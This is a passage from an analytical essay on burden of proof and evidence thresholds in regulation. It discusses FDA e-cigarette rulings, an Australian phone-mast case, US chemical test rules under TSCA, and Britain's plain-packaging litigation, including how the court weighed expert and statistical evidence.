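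The FDA has kept winning in other courts. Nine days before that ruling, the Ninth Circuit upheld a refusal because the company had not shown that its sweet flavours gave adult smokers an additional benefit (Eslinger, 2026, *9th Circ. Backs FDA's Denial Of Fruit-, Candy-Flavored Vapes*). In November the Fourth Circuit found nothing unlawful in the FDA's review of another company's flavoured liquids (Curley, 2026, *4th Circ. Won't Undo FDA Denial Of Flavored Vape Sales*). Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, a cautious regulator would, before its deadline, publish a rule stating which kinds of study it will accept, what applicants must compare their product with, and whether small firms may share data.

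### When the burden moves: a phone mast in Sydney

Telstra, an Australian telephone company, wanted to improve poor mobile coverage in Cheltenham, a suburb of Sydney, by building a base station there. Some residents and the local council feared that the radio waves would harm people's health. The dispute reached Chief Judge Brian Preston of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, who had to consider the precautionary principle because it forms part of the state's planning law. He set out how it works in New South Wales Land and Environment Court's *Telstra Corp Ltd v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006):

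1. There must be a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Nobody has to wait for the damage, but as the lawyers Bateman and Cashmere (2006), in *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*, emphasise, the threat must rest on objective scientific evidence.
2. There must be considerable scientific uncertainty about the damage. If scientists are already confident that it will happen, ordinary preventive measures are enough.
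3. If both conditions hold, the decision maker assumes that the threat is real. The developer then has to show that it does not exist or is negligible.
4. If the developer cannot show this, the decision maker still has to choose a proportionate response. The threat is one factor among several, and a refusal does not follow automatically.

The objectors lost at the first step. Telstra's mast would comply with the Australian standard on exposure to radio waves, and Preston would not second-guess a standard he considered authoritative and scientifically credible. As a precaution, the standard already required operators to avoid unnecessary exposure where they could do so at reasonable expense, and Telstra said it would. Because there was no evidence of serious harm at such low exposures, the burden of proof never moved to Telstra. The court found the residents' fears unjustified and approved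 the mast, noting that there was no other way to improve coverage.

The objectors could fairly say that science had not ruled out long-term effects, but this is true of almost any new technology. If uncertainty were enough, every developer would start with the burden of proof. Preston's first condition prevents that, though it gives people the least protection where nobody has looked for harm. Velarin, the invented varnish additive, would meet the condition because of its rat study, while a similar and equally dangerous additive that nobody had tested on rats would not.

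A legislature can close this gap by ordering tests or by tying the shift in the burden of proof to an easily checked fact, as the EU's AI Act does with its presumption about the largest models.

### Should industry carry the burden?

People who want producers to carry the burden of proof often argue that companies know most about their products, and the Tobacco Control Act requires applicants to report everything they know, or reasonably should know, about health risks. This argument supports a burden of production, which requires companies to hand over what they have, but the regulator could still have to persuade the court. Industry also isn't always the party withholding evidence. Wagner (1986), in *Environmental Regulation and the Doctrine of Scientific Uncertainty*, describes a laboratory that finished tests in 1966 linking the herbicide 2,4,5-T to deformities in the offspring of rats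 and mice. The results became public only in 1969, allegedly through a leak, and some people suspected the US Department of Agriculture of trying to hide them.

Incentives are a better reason to shift the burden of persuasion to the company. A company that can sell until somebody proves harm has little reason to pay for a study that might end its sales. If it has to prove its case before selling, it loses sales until it produces the evidence. It can also pass the cost of testing on to its customers, while the people the product might injure have no such income and may not know they are at risk.

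Industry usually answers that nobody can prove the absence of risk, since a study that finds no harm may have been too small, like the formaldehyde worker studies. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose 3,000 people use a product and none of them develops a certain disease. If the true risk were one in a thousand, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. So the study is just large enough to make a risk of one in a thousand look unlikely. To do the same for a risk of one in a million, researchers would need about three million people, and more if the disease also has other causes.

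This objection is valid against a law that demands proof of zero risk, but few laws do. Preston would have let Telstra succeed by showing that the threat was negligible, and the FDA requires a net benefit. Regulators can also require less proof where the possible harm is smaller.

In May 2026, the FDA authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time. Their maker, Glas, had built in a lock that opens only for a user who has verified their age with an official identity document and keeps a paired phone nearby. Glas had also run a three-month randomised trial with 400 smokers. According to National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes Glas Flavored ENDS Products, Opening an Age-Gating Pathway for Flavors* (2026) (ENDS is the official name for e-cigarettes), 21 per cent of those given its tobacco flavours stopped smoking, compared with 13 per cent of those given mango and blueberry. Perrone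 (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, reports that the FDA found no statistically significant difference between the two. Glas had not shown that fruit flavours help smokers more than tobacco flavours do, the same failure that had led the FDA to reject Triton's application. But the agency decided that Glas "did not have to demonstrate added adult benefit", because the lock made use by young people unlikely.

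The trial also shows how much the burden of proof matters. Its four groups of about a hundred smokers were too small to settle whether the flavours make a difference of a few percentage points. That inconclusive result counts against the maker if it has to prove that its flavours help, but it would count against the FDA if the agency had to prove that they do not.

When producers bear the burden of proof, small firms suffer most, because a trial costs much the same whatever the size of the firm. The FDA would not accept the literature review that Triton and its partners had jointly funded. By January 2025 it had authorised 34 e-cigarettes out of the millions submitted. Regulators can reduce the disadvantage to small firms by letting firms share trials of similar products, or by running the trials themselves and charging each firm a fee. They cannot remove it entirely, because evidence about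 one flavour or device may not hold for another.

The most serious objection to putting the burden of proof on industry is delay, because a slow approval can harm people just as a bad product can. More than 25 million Americans still smoke, and some of them might have switched to a product that was waiting for a decision. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds now want the courts to strike down the FDA's application rule. According to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*, they argue that the agency misses its legal deadlines and holds up their products for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market. If that is right, the burden falls mainly on companies that obey the law.

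Putting the burden on producers also achieves little if they can keep selling during the dispute. In 1970, American officials cancelled the use on food crops of 2,4,5-T, a herbicide sold since 1948. But a cancellation took effect only after the company had exhausted its appeals, and the manufacturers Dow and Hercules appealed over its use on rice. The herbicide's cancellation became final only in 1985.

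Conditional approval is a compromise. When it announced the Glas decision, the FDA (2026) required the company to measure and report how well it keeps young people away, and said it might withdraw the authorisation if youth use rose notably. Critics reply that this amounts to experimenting on the public. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *FDA's Authorization of Fruit-Flavored Glas E-Cigarettes Is Big Step Backward* (2026) points out that the FDA had itself noted a lack of real-world experience with locks meant to prevent youth use, in a draft guidance only two months earlier.

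Another weakness of withdrawal is that it returns much of the burden to the regulator, which has to act and defend its decision. An approval that expires avoids this. In the EU, for example, regulators can approve a medicine for an urgent need on early evidence for one year at a time, while the company completes its trials. To keep selling it after that, the company has to apply for renewal and show that the benefits still outweigh the risks.

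## Rules that order testing instead of restricting a product

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA can issue a test rule, which requires producers to generate safety data on a chemical without yet restricting its sale. This is a middle course between letting companies sell a chemical until someone proves harm and making them prove safety first.

The Act requires less evidence to order tests of a chemical than to restrict it. To restrict a chemical, the EPA must find that it "presents" an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment. To require tests, the agency need only find that the chemical "may present" such a risk, that existing data are insufficient to determine or predict its effects, and that testing is necessary to provide the missing data. The companies that make or process the chemical run the tests and share the cost. While Congress was writing the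 law, a House committee explained that if the agency could already show the risk, it ought to act against the chemical, and more tests would be pointless.

The word "may" could cover any risk between a wild guess and a probable harm. In the late 1980s chemical makers went to court several times over how much evidence the word requires.

### An acid and some gloves

Factories use 2-ethylhexanoic acid to make metal soaps and other industrial products. Consumers don't come into contact with the acid because the process uses it all up, but about 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year. In November 1986, the EPA ordered manufacturers to test whether it harmed organs or unborn children. A trade association and four companies challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988).

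Both sides agreed that risk depends on how toxic a chemical is and how much of it reaches people. As evidence of toxicity, the EPA cited a study in which single doses of the acid caused malformations in animal fetuses, though the agency itself called the study "inappropriate for assessing human risk". It also relied on the acid's chemical relatives, including valproic acid, an epilepsy drug with a similar structure that is known to harm embryos and the liver. In one experiment, harm to fetuses appeared in 71.1 per cent of the dosed group and 4.4 per cent of the controls. The doses in these studies were 10 to 30 times what the EPA expected a worker to receive, and the industry said the studies proved little about people. The judges replied that Congress had written the testing power for this situation. If flawed studies could not justify better ones, they said, the EPA would have to pay for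 the research itself or hope that somebody published it.

The EPA had no record of anyone getting the acid on their skin, but it inferred from the circumstances that this happened. Two plants made the acid and about a hundred processed it, so safety practices probably varied. Workers filled and emptied drums, took samples and cleaned equipment. No federal regulation required gloves, and the acid's smell was too mild to make people avoid it. The agency thought an occasional spill might deliver 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or about a teaspoonful for a 70-kilogram worker.

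The industry responded with two studies. A consultant surveyed companies about glove use, and Eastman Kodak soaked gloves in the acid for seven hours without any of it coming through. The EPA found flaws in both. The consultant had visited no factories and had questioned only managers, who knew that their answers would go into comments on the EPA's proposal. Kodak had tested two types of glove, nitrile and neoprene, but workers wore five, including cotton gloves with leather palms. It had also used the pure acid, although factories often mix it with mineral spirits, and some chemicals pass through gloves more easily in a mixture.

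The survey hurt the industry's case more than it helped. Eight per cent of the companies did not tell their workers to wear gloves, 20 per cent did not check whether they wore them, and 25 per cent said that the acid sometimes touched a worker's skin. The managers also described the spills and splashes. The industry's lawyer suggested at the hearing that they had been speaking hypothetically, but the questionnaire included a direct question about whether such contact occurred.

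### What the judges decided

The court rejected the companies' first argument, that the EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. It noted that Congress had used "may present" for testing and "presents or will present" for restriction, and that even the restriction clause required only a "reasonable basis". If testing required a probability above 50 per cent, restriction would require a still higher one, and nothing in the law suggested that. The committee reports referred to a "basis for concern" and ruled out only "mere conjecture or speculation". The court therefore required the EPA to have a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting that people were exposed to the acid and that it was toxic enough at that exposure to pose an unreasonable risk.

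The second dispute was over whether the EPA could keep relying on inference once the companies had cast doubt on its evidence. The companies accepted that the agency could begin with circumstantial evidence, but said it then had to produce direct evidence, such as measurements or witnesses. The judges thought the total weight of the evidence mattered more than its kind. The EPA could rely on its inferences unless the industry's evidence left the chance of exposure merely theoretical or speculative. A company can meet that test, but not just by pointing to a gap in the agency's case. The acid makers would have needed something like an inspection of a good sample of plants that found no contact at all.

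Finally, the court rejected the companies' claim that rare and brief exposure could never justify a test rule. It held that such exposure could justify one if a single dose of the chemical might cause harm, as the EPA suspected of substances that affect a fetus. Accidents that are rare for each worker also happen more often across a workforce of hundreds.

The court combined this low threshold with close review. The Act required judges to check that "substantial evidence" in the whole record supported a test rule, and Congress had meant this as a more searching review than most agency rules receive. The EPA therefore had to prove very little about the acid, but it had to do so with facts and reasons that a court could inspect.

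### Three other chemicals

Eight months earlier, in *Ausimont U.S.A. Incorporated v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the Third Circuit had upheld a test rule for four gases that manufacturers turn into plastics, oils and resins. The companies kept the gases in sealed equipment and said that high readings came only from upsets and unusual work practices. However, their own survey showed that workers had not been wearing respirators when readings went above two parts per million. The judges said the agency had to produce substantial evidence "to demonstrate not fact, but doubt and uncertainty". Their standard fell between the two sides' positions. It required more than scientific curiosity, but "an existing possibility of harm" that raised "reasonable and legitimate cause for concern" was enough.

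In *Ausimont*, the makers had attacked a study linking one of the gases to cancer, and the court thought such attacks strengthened the case for testing. By that reasoning alone, an agency could justify testing with any evidence, because weaker studies leave more doubt. But the agency also needs some positive reason to worry. The EPA had the published cancer study, scientists' suspicion that a chemically similar substance caused cancer, and records of leaks.

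The EPA did worse with mesityl oxide, which companies used to make an industrial solvent. Its own file described a few hundred workers, an enclosed process and falling use. At the hearing, its lawyer said use was now growing, while the companies said it had fallen so far that only about 100 workers were involved. In *Shell Chemical Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the Fifth Circuit called the case close, suspended the rule and sent it back for up-to-date facts. The court did not decide how much risk the agency had to show, but it observed that the Act must require some finding of risk, because otherwise the EPA could order tests on every chemical the Act covers.

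For cumene, a liquid used to make phenol and acetone, the EPA dropped the "may present" finding. It had proposed tests for cancer and genetic damage but abandoned them after the industry submitted negative results and cast doubt on a study the agency had cited. Companies can therefore defeat a suspicion of harm with data. The agency kept other tests under a separate clause of the Act, which covers chemicals that are produced in substantial quantities and reach the environment or people in substantial quantities. This clause requires no suspicion of harm, but the EPA must still find that data are lacking and tests are necessary.

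In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1990), the Fifth Circuit reviewed an EPA rule that ordered companies to test cumene. The EPA estimated that plants leaked three million pounds of it a year, in areas where about 13.5 million people lived, while the industry's estimate was 844,000 pounds. The court accepted the EPA's number as a reasonable rough estimate, but found no evidence for the agency's claim that the plants also released cumene into water. It sent the rule back chiefly because the EPA had never explained what it meant by "substantial". In 1981 the agency had said it would decide case by case until it had more experience, and nine years later it had still published no criteria. Its lawyers offered a definition in court, based on the number of people exposed, but the judges refused to consider a reason that the agency had not given when it made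 the rule. The companies probably gained little from the ruling, because the court left the rule in force in the meantime and assumed that they had already finished the first round of tests.

### What survives of the 1988 ruling

The D.C. Circuit found that Congress had not clearly answered any of the three questions before it, so it asked only whether the EPA's reading was reasonable. It expressly declined to decide whether the industry's reading might also be permissible. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this kind of deference and told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves, but said it was not reopening earlier rulings that had relied on deference.

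The 1988 decision therefore remains a precedent in the D.C. Circuit, but a court elsewhere could reconsider the question. That court would probably still reject a "more likely than not" standard, because the statute distinguishes "may present" from "presents" and Congress kept the "may present" clause when it rewrote the Act in 2016. The *Ausimont* judges also reached much the same result mostly by interpreting the words themselves. The ruling on inference is even more secure, since it concerns how to weigh evidence and barely depends on this statute. The exact threshold is the least secure part. The D.C. Circuit had said that Congress left it to the EPA's "discretion and expertise" to bridge the distance between speculation and probability, and a court today might want to set the threshold itself, perhaps somewhat higher than "more than theoretical".

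A week after *Loper Bright*, the D.C. Circuit cited its 1988 standard without questioning it, but the case concerned a newer power to which that standard does not apply.

### Test orders

Under the original Act, the EPA could require tests only by making a full rule, a slow process that involved a published proposal and public comments. A committee of government scientists recommended mesityl oxide for testing in 1979, and the EPA finished its rule in 1986. For the plastics gases, the process took from 1980 to 1987. In 2016 Congress let the agency send orders directly to companies, without advance notice, when it needs new information to evaluate a chemical's risks.

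The EPA does not have to find again that such a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. It has usually made that finding already, because the Act uses the same standard to define the "high-priority" chemicals that the agency must evaluate. To use this faster process, the EPA must publish a statement of need that explains how it used existing information, why it wants an order instead of a rule, and why any tests on vertebrate animals are unavoidable. Companies can respond by testing, or by submitting existing studies and asking the EPA to drop the demand.

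The first court opinion on this power went against the EPA, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024). In March 2022 the agency had ordered seven companies to test how the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane affects earthworms and the breeding of bobwhite quail. Their trade group, the Vinyl Institute, agreed to run the tests but sued over the quail test. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the order in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) because the EPA had not publicly explained why existing information was not enough.

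The EPA had explanations for most of what the judges found missing. For example, it said that toxicologists do not apply results from mammals to birds, and that the computer models it had tried dealt with aquatic species or human cancer. But it had left these reasons in internal spreadsheets or first gave them in court. The judges ignored anything the public could not have seen when the order came out, including an estimate that the quail test would cost $288,283. They also refused to let the Vinyl Institute add a consultant's report to the file, because the group could have sent it to the EPA in reply to the order.

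The more important dispute was whether birds encountered enough of the solvent to warrant a test order. The Vinyl Institute (2023) argued in its brief that they did not. Two of the three judges held that the EPA did not have to show any particular level of exposure before ordering tests. The agency had monitoring data showing the solvent in water and soil, and it needed information about birds to complete its evaluation. The third judge did not join that part of the opinion.

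The ruling should be easy for the EPA to satisfy, since it mostly requires the agency to publish what it already knows. Yet test orders have almost stopped. In *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, a law firm's review, Duvall, Carra and colleagues (2026) count none between October 2024 and late June 2026, and expect none until companies hand over existing studies in 2027. The EPA had expected to issue about 14 a year in fiscal 2024 to 2026, according to Bergeson & Campbell. In July 2026, the firm separately reported, in *B&C® Consortia Management Comments Quoted in Inside EPA Article* (2026), that a court had put on hold the first known challenge to a test order since the quail case. A low threshold lets an agency order tests but does not require it to. Citizens can petition the EPA to require tests, and if it refuses, a district judge considers the matter afresh, as the Fourth Circuit has explained.

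### What a test is worth

The threshold for ordering a test should be lower than the threshold for a ban because a mistaken test order costs less and leaves the regulator better informed. Suppose that leaving velarin, the invented varnish additive, on sale for twenty years would do $900 million of harm if it is dangerous, while banning it would waste $100 million if it is harmless. The harm is nine times the cost, so the threshold for a ban is again 10 per cent. Now suppose a study costs $3 million, takes two years and gives the right answer. Velarin stays on sale during the study, so a tenth of the harm still happens if it is dangerous. The table gives the expected loss from each choice in millions of dollars.

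| Probability that velarin is harmful | Do nothing | Test first | Ban now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 3.1 | 99.9 |
| 5% | 45 | 7.5 | 95 |
| 40% | 360 | 39 | 60 |
| 70% | 630 | 66 | 30 |

With these figures, testing is the best choice when the probability of harm is between about 0.4 and 51 per cent. Below that range, the suspicion is too weak to justify spending $3 million, and above it, the delay does more damage than a mistaken ban would. The upper limit is close to "more likely than not" by coincidence, and a slower study would lower it. But the pattern fits the Act's two tiers, and it would also hold for a rule requiring AI developers to run evaluations, provided the evaluations were informative.

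Real tests are less informative than this one because animal results can overstate or understate a risk. A test is also useless if no possible result would change what the regulator does. The Vinyl Institute made this point well when it objected to the quail test. If birds encounter almost none of the solvent, even a bad result would be no reason to restrict it. The court answered that the Act does not require the EPA to settle how much exposure occurs before ordering a test. That is sound law, but it doesn't show that the test was worth the money. A sensible regulator would measure exposure first where doing so is cheap.

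Industry's main objection is that companies can have to pay millions because of a weak suspicion. In *Ausimont* the EPA put the cost of its tests at $4.8 million to $6.2 million, and the companies expected $5 million to $9 million. Spread over the EPA's estimate of sales, this came to about three cents a pound, and the gases had no substitutes, so customers would pay. For a chemical that sold a tenth as much, the same tests would cost about thirty cents a pound, and its maker might stop selling it even if it were harmless. The Third Circuit also noted that thousands of chemicals are on the market. At $3 million each, testing a thousand of them would cost $3 billion, so an agency has to choose, and it must give a reason for its choice to make the "may present" finding.

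Test orders can also be badly designed. An affiliate of Bergeson & Campbell that manages joint testing for companies complained that the EPA's January 2021 test orders for nine chemicals told companies to measure workers' skin exposure by wiping their hands, using an unvalidated method and equipment that either was not for sale or did not work with those chemicals. The affiliate's clients pay for such tests, so it has an interest in the matter, but the faults it described are specific. Companies might have pointed them out during public comment, a stage that Congress removed when it let the EPA order tests without rulemaking.

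## Qualitative evidence against industry statistics in the British plain-packaging case

In the American cases, companies mostly disputed that their products were dangerous at the doses people received. Tobacco companies could not make that argument when they went to court over Britain's plain cigarette packs in 2015, and they accepted the medical consensus that smoking does profound harm. They argued instead that plain packs would not reduce smoking and might well increase it. The British government relied largely on surveys, focus groups and expert opinion. The companies countered with statistical models of smoking in Australia, the first country to require plain packs.

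The Standardised Packaging of Tobacco Products Regulations 2015 allow cigarettes to be sold only in drab brown packs, with the brand name in a small standard typeface. British American Tobacco (BAT), Philip Morris, Japan Tobacco International (JTI), Imperial and firms that make the paper for cigarette tips challenged the regulations in the High Court. Mr Justice Green heard the case over seven days in December 2015. His 1,000-paragraph judgment, *Tobacco Packaging* (Green, 2016), rejected all 17 grounds of challenge the day before the rules took effect.

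Many of the grounds of challenge concerned trade marks, but the evidence mattered most to the claim that the rules were disproportionate, meaning unsuitable, unnecessary or unfairly balanced against the companies' rights. Recent rulings required the judge to reach his own conclusion on this, using the latest evidence. The companies could submit studies that neither ministers nor Parliament had seen, whereas American judges had considered only the agency's file. By the end, the companies relied on 25 expert reports and the government on five.

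### Surveys, focus groups and two reviews

The government reasoned that branding makes cigarettes attractive, distracts from health warnings and leads smokers to think some brands are safer than others. If plain packs weakened those effects, fewer children would start smoking and more adults would quit.

In 2011 the Department of Health commissioned researchers at the University of Stirling to review the evidence. They examined 37 studies of how people react to plain and branded packs, and found strong evidence that plain packs were less appealing, made people remember and believe the warnings more, and reduced confusion about which cigarettes were more harmful. Two years later the team reviewed 17 more studies, which supported these findings.

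The parties called changes in what people think "intermediate effects", because a smoker can dislike a pack and still buy it. The Stirling team acknowledged this weakness. Many of the studies asked about hypothetical situations, many had significant flaws, and none was a randomised trial.

In July 2013 ministers decided to wait for results from Australia, where plain packs had become compulsory the previous December. Members of Parliament were impatient, and in November the government asked Sir Cyril Chantler, a paediatrician and medical researcher, to review the evidence again. He met the industry's experts and health campaigners, published transcripts of his main meetings with each side, and travelled to Australia. He also commissioned academics at Southampton and King's College London to appraise the Stirling review's qualitative and quantitative studies separately.

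Chantler explained that no ethics committee would approve the ideal experiment, which would compare how many non-smoking children took up smoking with branded packs and with plain ones. He called the evidence on plain packs "relatively modest" but said it pointed in a single direction, and he knew of no convincing evidence to the contrary. He concluded that plain packs would very likely contribute, over time, to a modest but important fall in smoking.

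Much of this reasoning depends on consistency. If 37 studies have different faults and still agree, the faults are unlikely to explain the agreement. But studies that all ask people what they might do could all be wrong in the same way. Chantler therefore needed other evidence to connect attitudes with behaviour, which he found in the wider research on marketing. Earlier studies had reported that adolescents who saw more tobacco advertising were more likely to start smoking, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as parents who smoked.

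### Asking experts for a number

None of this told ministers how many people would stop smoking. For that they relied on expert elicitation, a method in which researchers question specialists in a structured way to estimate something nobody has measured. Pechey, Spiegelhalter and Marteau interviewed 33 tobacco-control specialists by telephone, 14 from Britain, 12 from Australia and 7 from North America. The procedure had several steps:

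1. The researchers sent everyone the same review of the evidence.
2. They gave each expert the current smoking rates and asked for the most likely rates two years after plain packs came in, if nothing else changed.
3. They asked for the highest and lowest plausible figures. People tend to make such ranges too narrow, so the interviewer checked that the expert would be extremely surprised by a result outside the range, which they described as a 1 per cent chance.
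4. They asked for the reasons behind the figures, and then pooled the answers.

The median expert expected the share of adults who smoked to fall by 1 percentage point, from 21 per cent, and the share of children aged 11 to 15 who had ever smoked to fall by 3 points, from 27 per cent. The pooled ranges ran from no change to a fall of 2.25 points for adults and 6.1 points for children. No expert thought an increase was the likely outcome.

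The method lets readers see how much the experts' guesses differ. It cannot add information that the experts do not have, and some of them complained about the lack of hard data. All 33 had read the same review, so their answers were closer to 33 opinions of the same evidence than to independent pieces of evidence. The companies also objected that the experts were anonymous and "far from impartial".

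Officials nevertheless used these figures to estimate costs and benefits over ten years. After subtracting the effect they expected from new EU rules, they valued the health gains at £29 billion. With some smaller items, the benefits came to about £30 billion and the costs to £5.2 billion, of which £5 billion was mostly lost tobacco tax. A smaller fall in smoking would also reduce the tax loss, and the other costs were only about £0.2 billion, so on the officials' figures plain packs would cover their costs with about a hundredth of the predicted effect. Even if the government lost the full £5 billion, a little over a sixth would be enough.

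The decision depended on whether plain packs would reduce or increase smoking, not on the exact size of the effect, which telephone interviews would be a poor way to estimate. If plain packs increased smoking, the policy would harm health instead of improving it, so the companies had good reason to argue that smoking would increase.

### The companies' "hard" data

The companies argued that smokers pay extra for premium brands because of their image. When all packs look drab, some switch to cheaper brands, which the industry calls "downtrading". They then pay less per cigarette, and people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Total smoking would therefore rise unless plain packs also made people want to smoke less.

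An economist who advised Chantler accepted that smokers would probably downtrade, but took this as a sign that the policy was working. If a plain pack is less desirable, people will pay less for it, and when demand falls, the price and the quantity sold normally both fall. Both accounts are coherent, but they differ over whether branding makes people want to smoke or only makes them prefer one brand to another. The Stirling studies and the companies' own market research both bore on that question, which is why the companies' internal documents became so important in the case.

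The companies argued that Australia's experience had settled the matter. They said Parliament had relied on "soft" evidence, such as surveys, focus groups, elicitation and psychological tests, because nothing better was available. Australia had since produced "hard" figures on how many people smoked and how much, in a market similar to Britain's, and the companies said these made all the earlier evidence worthless. Their experts analysed the figures with regressions, statistical models that estimate how an outcome varies with several factors at once, such as price and packaging, and concluded that plain packs had increased smoking.

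One of these experts, Professor Mulligan, relied on two papers by Kaul and Wolf of the University of Zurich. Kaul and Wolf had estimated the trend in Australian smoking before plain packs and looked for a faster fall afterwards, but found none. British officials had already criticised the papers for low statistical power, which made them unlikely to detect a small effect. Mulligan replied that Kaul and Wolf had not allowed for changes in cigarette prices, which alone should have pushed smoking below its trend. Since it had not fallen below the trend, he reasoned that plain packs must have pushed it up.

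That inference works only if the data were good enough to show the effect of prices. Suppose researchers survey 5,000 adults before a new rule and 5,000 afterwards, and about 20 per cent of them smoke. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of 1.6 percentage points between the surveys, so the researchers would often miss the predicted fall of 1 point or a similar fall caused by prices. To measure a change to within half a point, they would need about 49,000 people in each survey. Many years of data help, but anyone who infers a hidden rise from a missing fall must first show that the study would have detected the fall.

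The government also had regressions. Its economist, Professor Chaloupka, found that plain packs were working in Australia, and a review that the Australian government published in 2016 supported him. The companies alleged several "hard-edged" errors in his work. They said that he had abandoned his own models and that these made no allowance for the time smokers take to respond to a price change. If smokers react slowly to a tax rise, a model without a delay may attribute to plain packs a fall in smoking that the tax caused.

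Mulligan had altered the model to allow for the delay. Chaloupka objected that the altered model included measures that rose and fell together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The companies answered that this objection identified at most a fault in Mulligan's changes and did not defend the original model.

### How the judge weighed the two kinds of evidence

Justice Green did not accept that new figures displaced the older studies. He first considered the qualitative evidence separately, on the three intermediate effects and on whether those effects could offset the effect of cheaper cigarettes, and then turned to the regressions. He then read all the evidence together and found that the government's regressions agreed with the qualitative research and the Australian review, and that the companies' evidence was "far from" compelling.

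He drew on guidance from competition regulators, who often receive statistical models from companies under investigation. The European Commission tells its officials to check whether such a model is consistent with other evidence, including qualitative evidence like customers' responses and internal documents. It warns that models rarely prove anything by themselves, because they simplify reality and depend on assumptions.

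The Australian case shows why it is sensible to consider both kinds of evidence. The counts of smokers were hard data, but the claim that plain packs had raised them was an estimate that depended on how the model treated prices. In surveys and focus groups, researchers could change only the pack, so they could be fairly sure that it caused the reaction, but they could not see whether anyone smoked less a year later. When both kinds of evidence point the same way, an error could explain the result only if it affected both.

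The judge also said that his decision on proportionality did not depend on the faults he found in the companies' methods. In his view the government had "simply proven" its case, and the faults only reinforced that conclusion. This matters because faults in the companies' reports could not have made up for weak evidence from the government.

The judge's reasoning is more vulnerable where it depends on the regressions. Diethelm and Farley reanalysed Kaul and Wolf's data and reached the opposite conclusion, and counsel for Philip Morris then attacked their work in her closing submissions. The judge wrote that he was "not (remotely) in a position to decide who is right". He also warned that such technical disputes could overwhelm the courts, and that sound challenges might fail because no judge could work through the evidence. His ruling is therefore easier to defend as a finding that many different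 sources agreed than as a verdict on any single model.

### Five tests for an expert's evidence

A separate ground of challenge was that officials had given only "limited weight" to the companies' expert evidence during the consultation. The government replied that the evidence fell below the standards of good research. The judge agreed, and explained how he would assess any expert who takes part in such a dispute. His criteria come down to five tests:

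1. **Independence.** An expert who depends on an interested party for money may be biased, and so may one who looks only for confirmation of what they already believe. Disclosing the interest helps, but it may not be enough when the subject is too complex for the reader to see whether the bias has affected the result.
2. **Peer review.** Other specialists should have had the chance to find mistakes. Research without peer review is not necessarily bad, but its absence is a reason for doubt, especially if the author avoided review deliberately.
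3. **Consistency with the company's own documents.** An expert who gives an opinion about smokers for a tobacco company should look at what that company's own research found about smokers.
4. **Engagement with contrary literature.** An expert may disagree with earlier research, but has to discuss it and explain the disagreement.
5. **Checkability.** Others must be able to test the assumptions and repeat the calculations. Britain's competition regulator, for example, expects companies to be ready to supply their raw data and computer code, and to explain any data they have removed.

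The judge applied these tests flexibly, to decide how much weight the evidence deserved. A doctor who gives an opinion in a negligence case need not publish it in a journal first, and a six-week consultation leaves no time for peer review. Even in such cases, he said, experts can fairly be criticised if they ignore the literature against them. A court also could not exclude evidence simply because it came from a tobacco company.

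Officials had treated the companies' arguments in much the same way. Their advice to ministers set out the industry's objections, and a 52-paragraph annex reviewed the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence for plain packs. The advice never recommended discounting the companies' evidence for poor methods.

### What the companies' experts did wrong

In August 2014, Professor McKeganey wrote a report for BAT concluding that children start smoking for reasons other than the pack. He also complained that some tobacco researchers had become campaigners who sacrificed openness to win a political war. The judge criticised him mainly for not dealing with the evidence against him, which included many peer-reviewed studies, the industry's own research and the findings of an American court. The judge called the report "slanted and partial" and wrote that it gave the impression that this material did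 not exist. The report also failed to comply with the English rules on expert evidence, which require experts to consider facts that might detract from their opinions.

JTI asked Professor Steinberg whether the rules were likely to discourage children from smoking. He regarded the industry's own marketing research as irrelevant, because Britain had already banned most other forms of tobacco promotion. The government's lawyers answered that branding on packs had been legal until these rules, so research on how it worked was directly relevant. The judge agreed, and thought that staff who study their customers every day often understand a market better than any outside expert.

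Professor Mulligan and other company experts relied on papers by Kaul and Wolf that had not been peer reviewed. There was also evidence that the tobacco industry had funded the papers. The judge objected that a company could fund a study, pay a second expert to rely on it, and so make one untested result look like a growing body of research. He did not say that the papers were wrong.

Professor Hammond, an expert for the government, made many of the criticisms of the companies' evidence. He noted that six of the companies' experts had reviewed more than 90 studies and reports and accepted none as relevant and reliable. Seven of the nine reports he examined contained neither the word "nicotine" nor the word "addiction". He also could not find any study by these experts that met the standards they demanded of others. The judge checked Hammond's criticisms against the court file and found them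 essentially accurate, though he thought some were ordinary disagreements about economics. The judge also acknowledged that the companies' evidence varied in quality and that some of it was of high quality.

The companies' own documents were mostly missing. When the judge asked about them, JTI replied that it had "no interest" in information about smoking by minors and did not accept marketing data about them. Philip Morris said it had made no detailed assessment of how plain packs affected smoking in Australia. The judge found the first statement "remarkable" because about 600 British children aged 11 to 15 started smoking every day, and the second "perplexing" because the companies said the new rules threatened them with enormous losses. He suspected that the companies avoided such research because a court might one day read it.

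### The companies' answers

The companies accused the government's experts of the same faults. They said Hammond had worked on more than 50 research grants and contracts worth over 60 million Canadian dollars, mainly in tobacco control, and had not disclosed that he was closely involved in the elicitation study. The leader of the Stirling review had assessed some of his own work, and six researchers had written or co-written 32 of the 52 studies it considered.

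The judge thought there was "some force" in the description of Hammond as a tobacco-control man. He also did not wholly dismiss the idea that specialists who feel strongly about smoking might be unconsciously biased. He said he therefore applied the tests to all the evidence, whoever had submitted it.

This complaint is strongest against the elicitation study, whose results were only the experts' opinions, and weaker against an experiment whose data a sceptic can reanalyse. Hammond's report, like the companies' reports, was written for the litigation, so the government's advantage in peer review came only from the published studies behind the reports.

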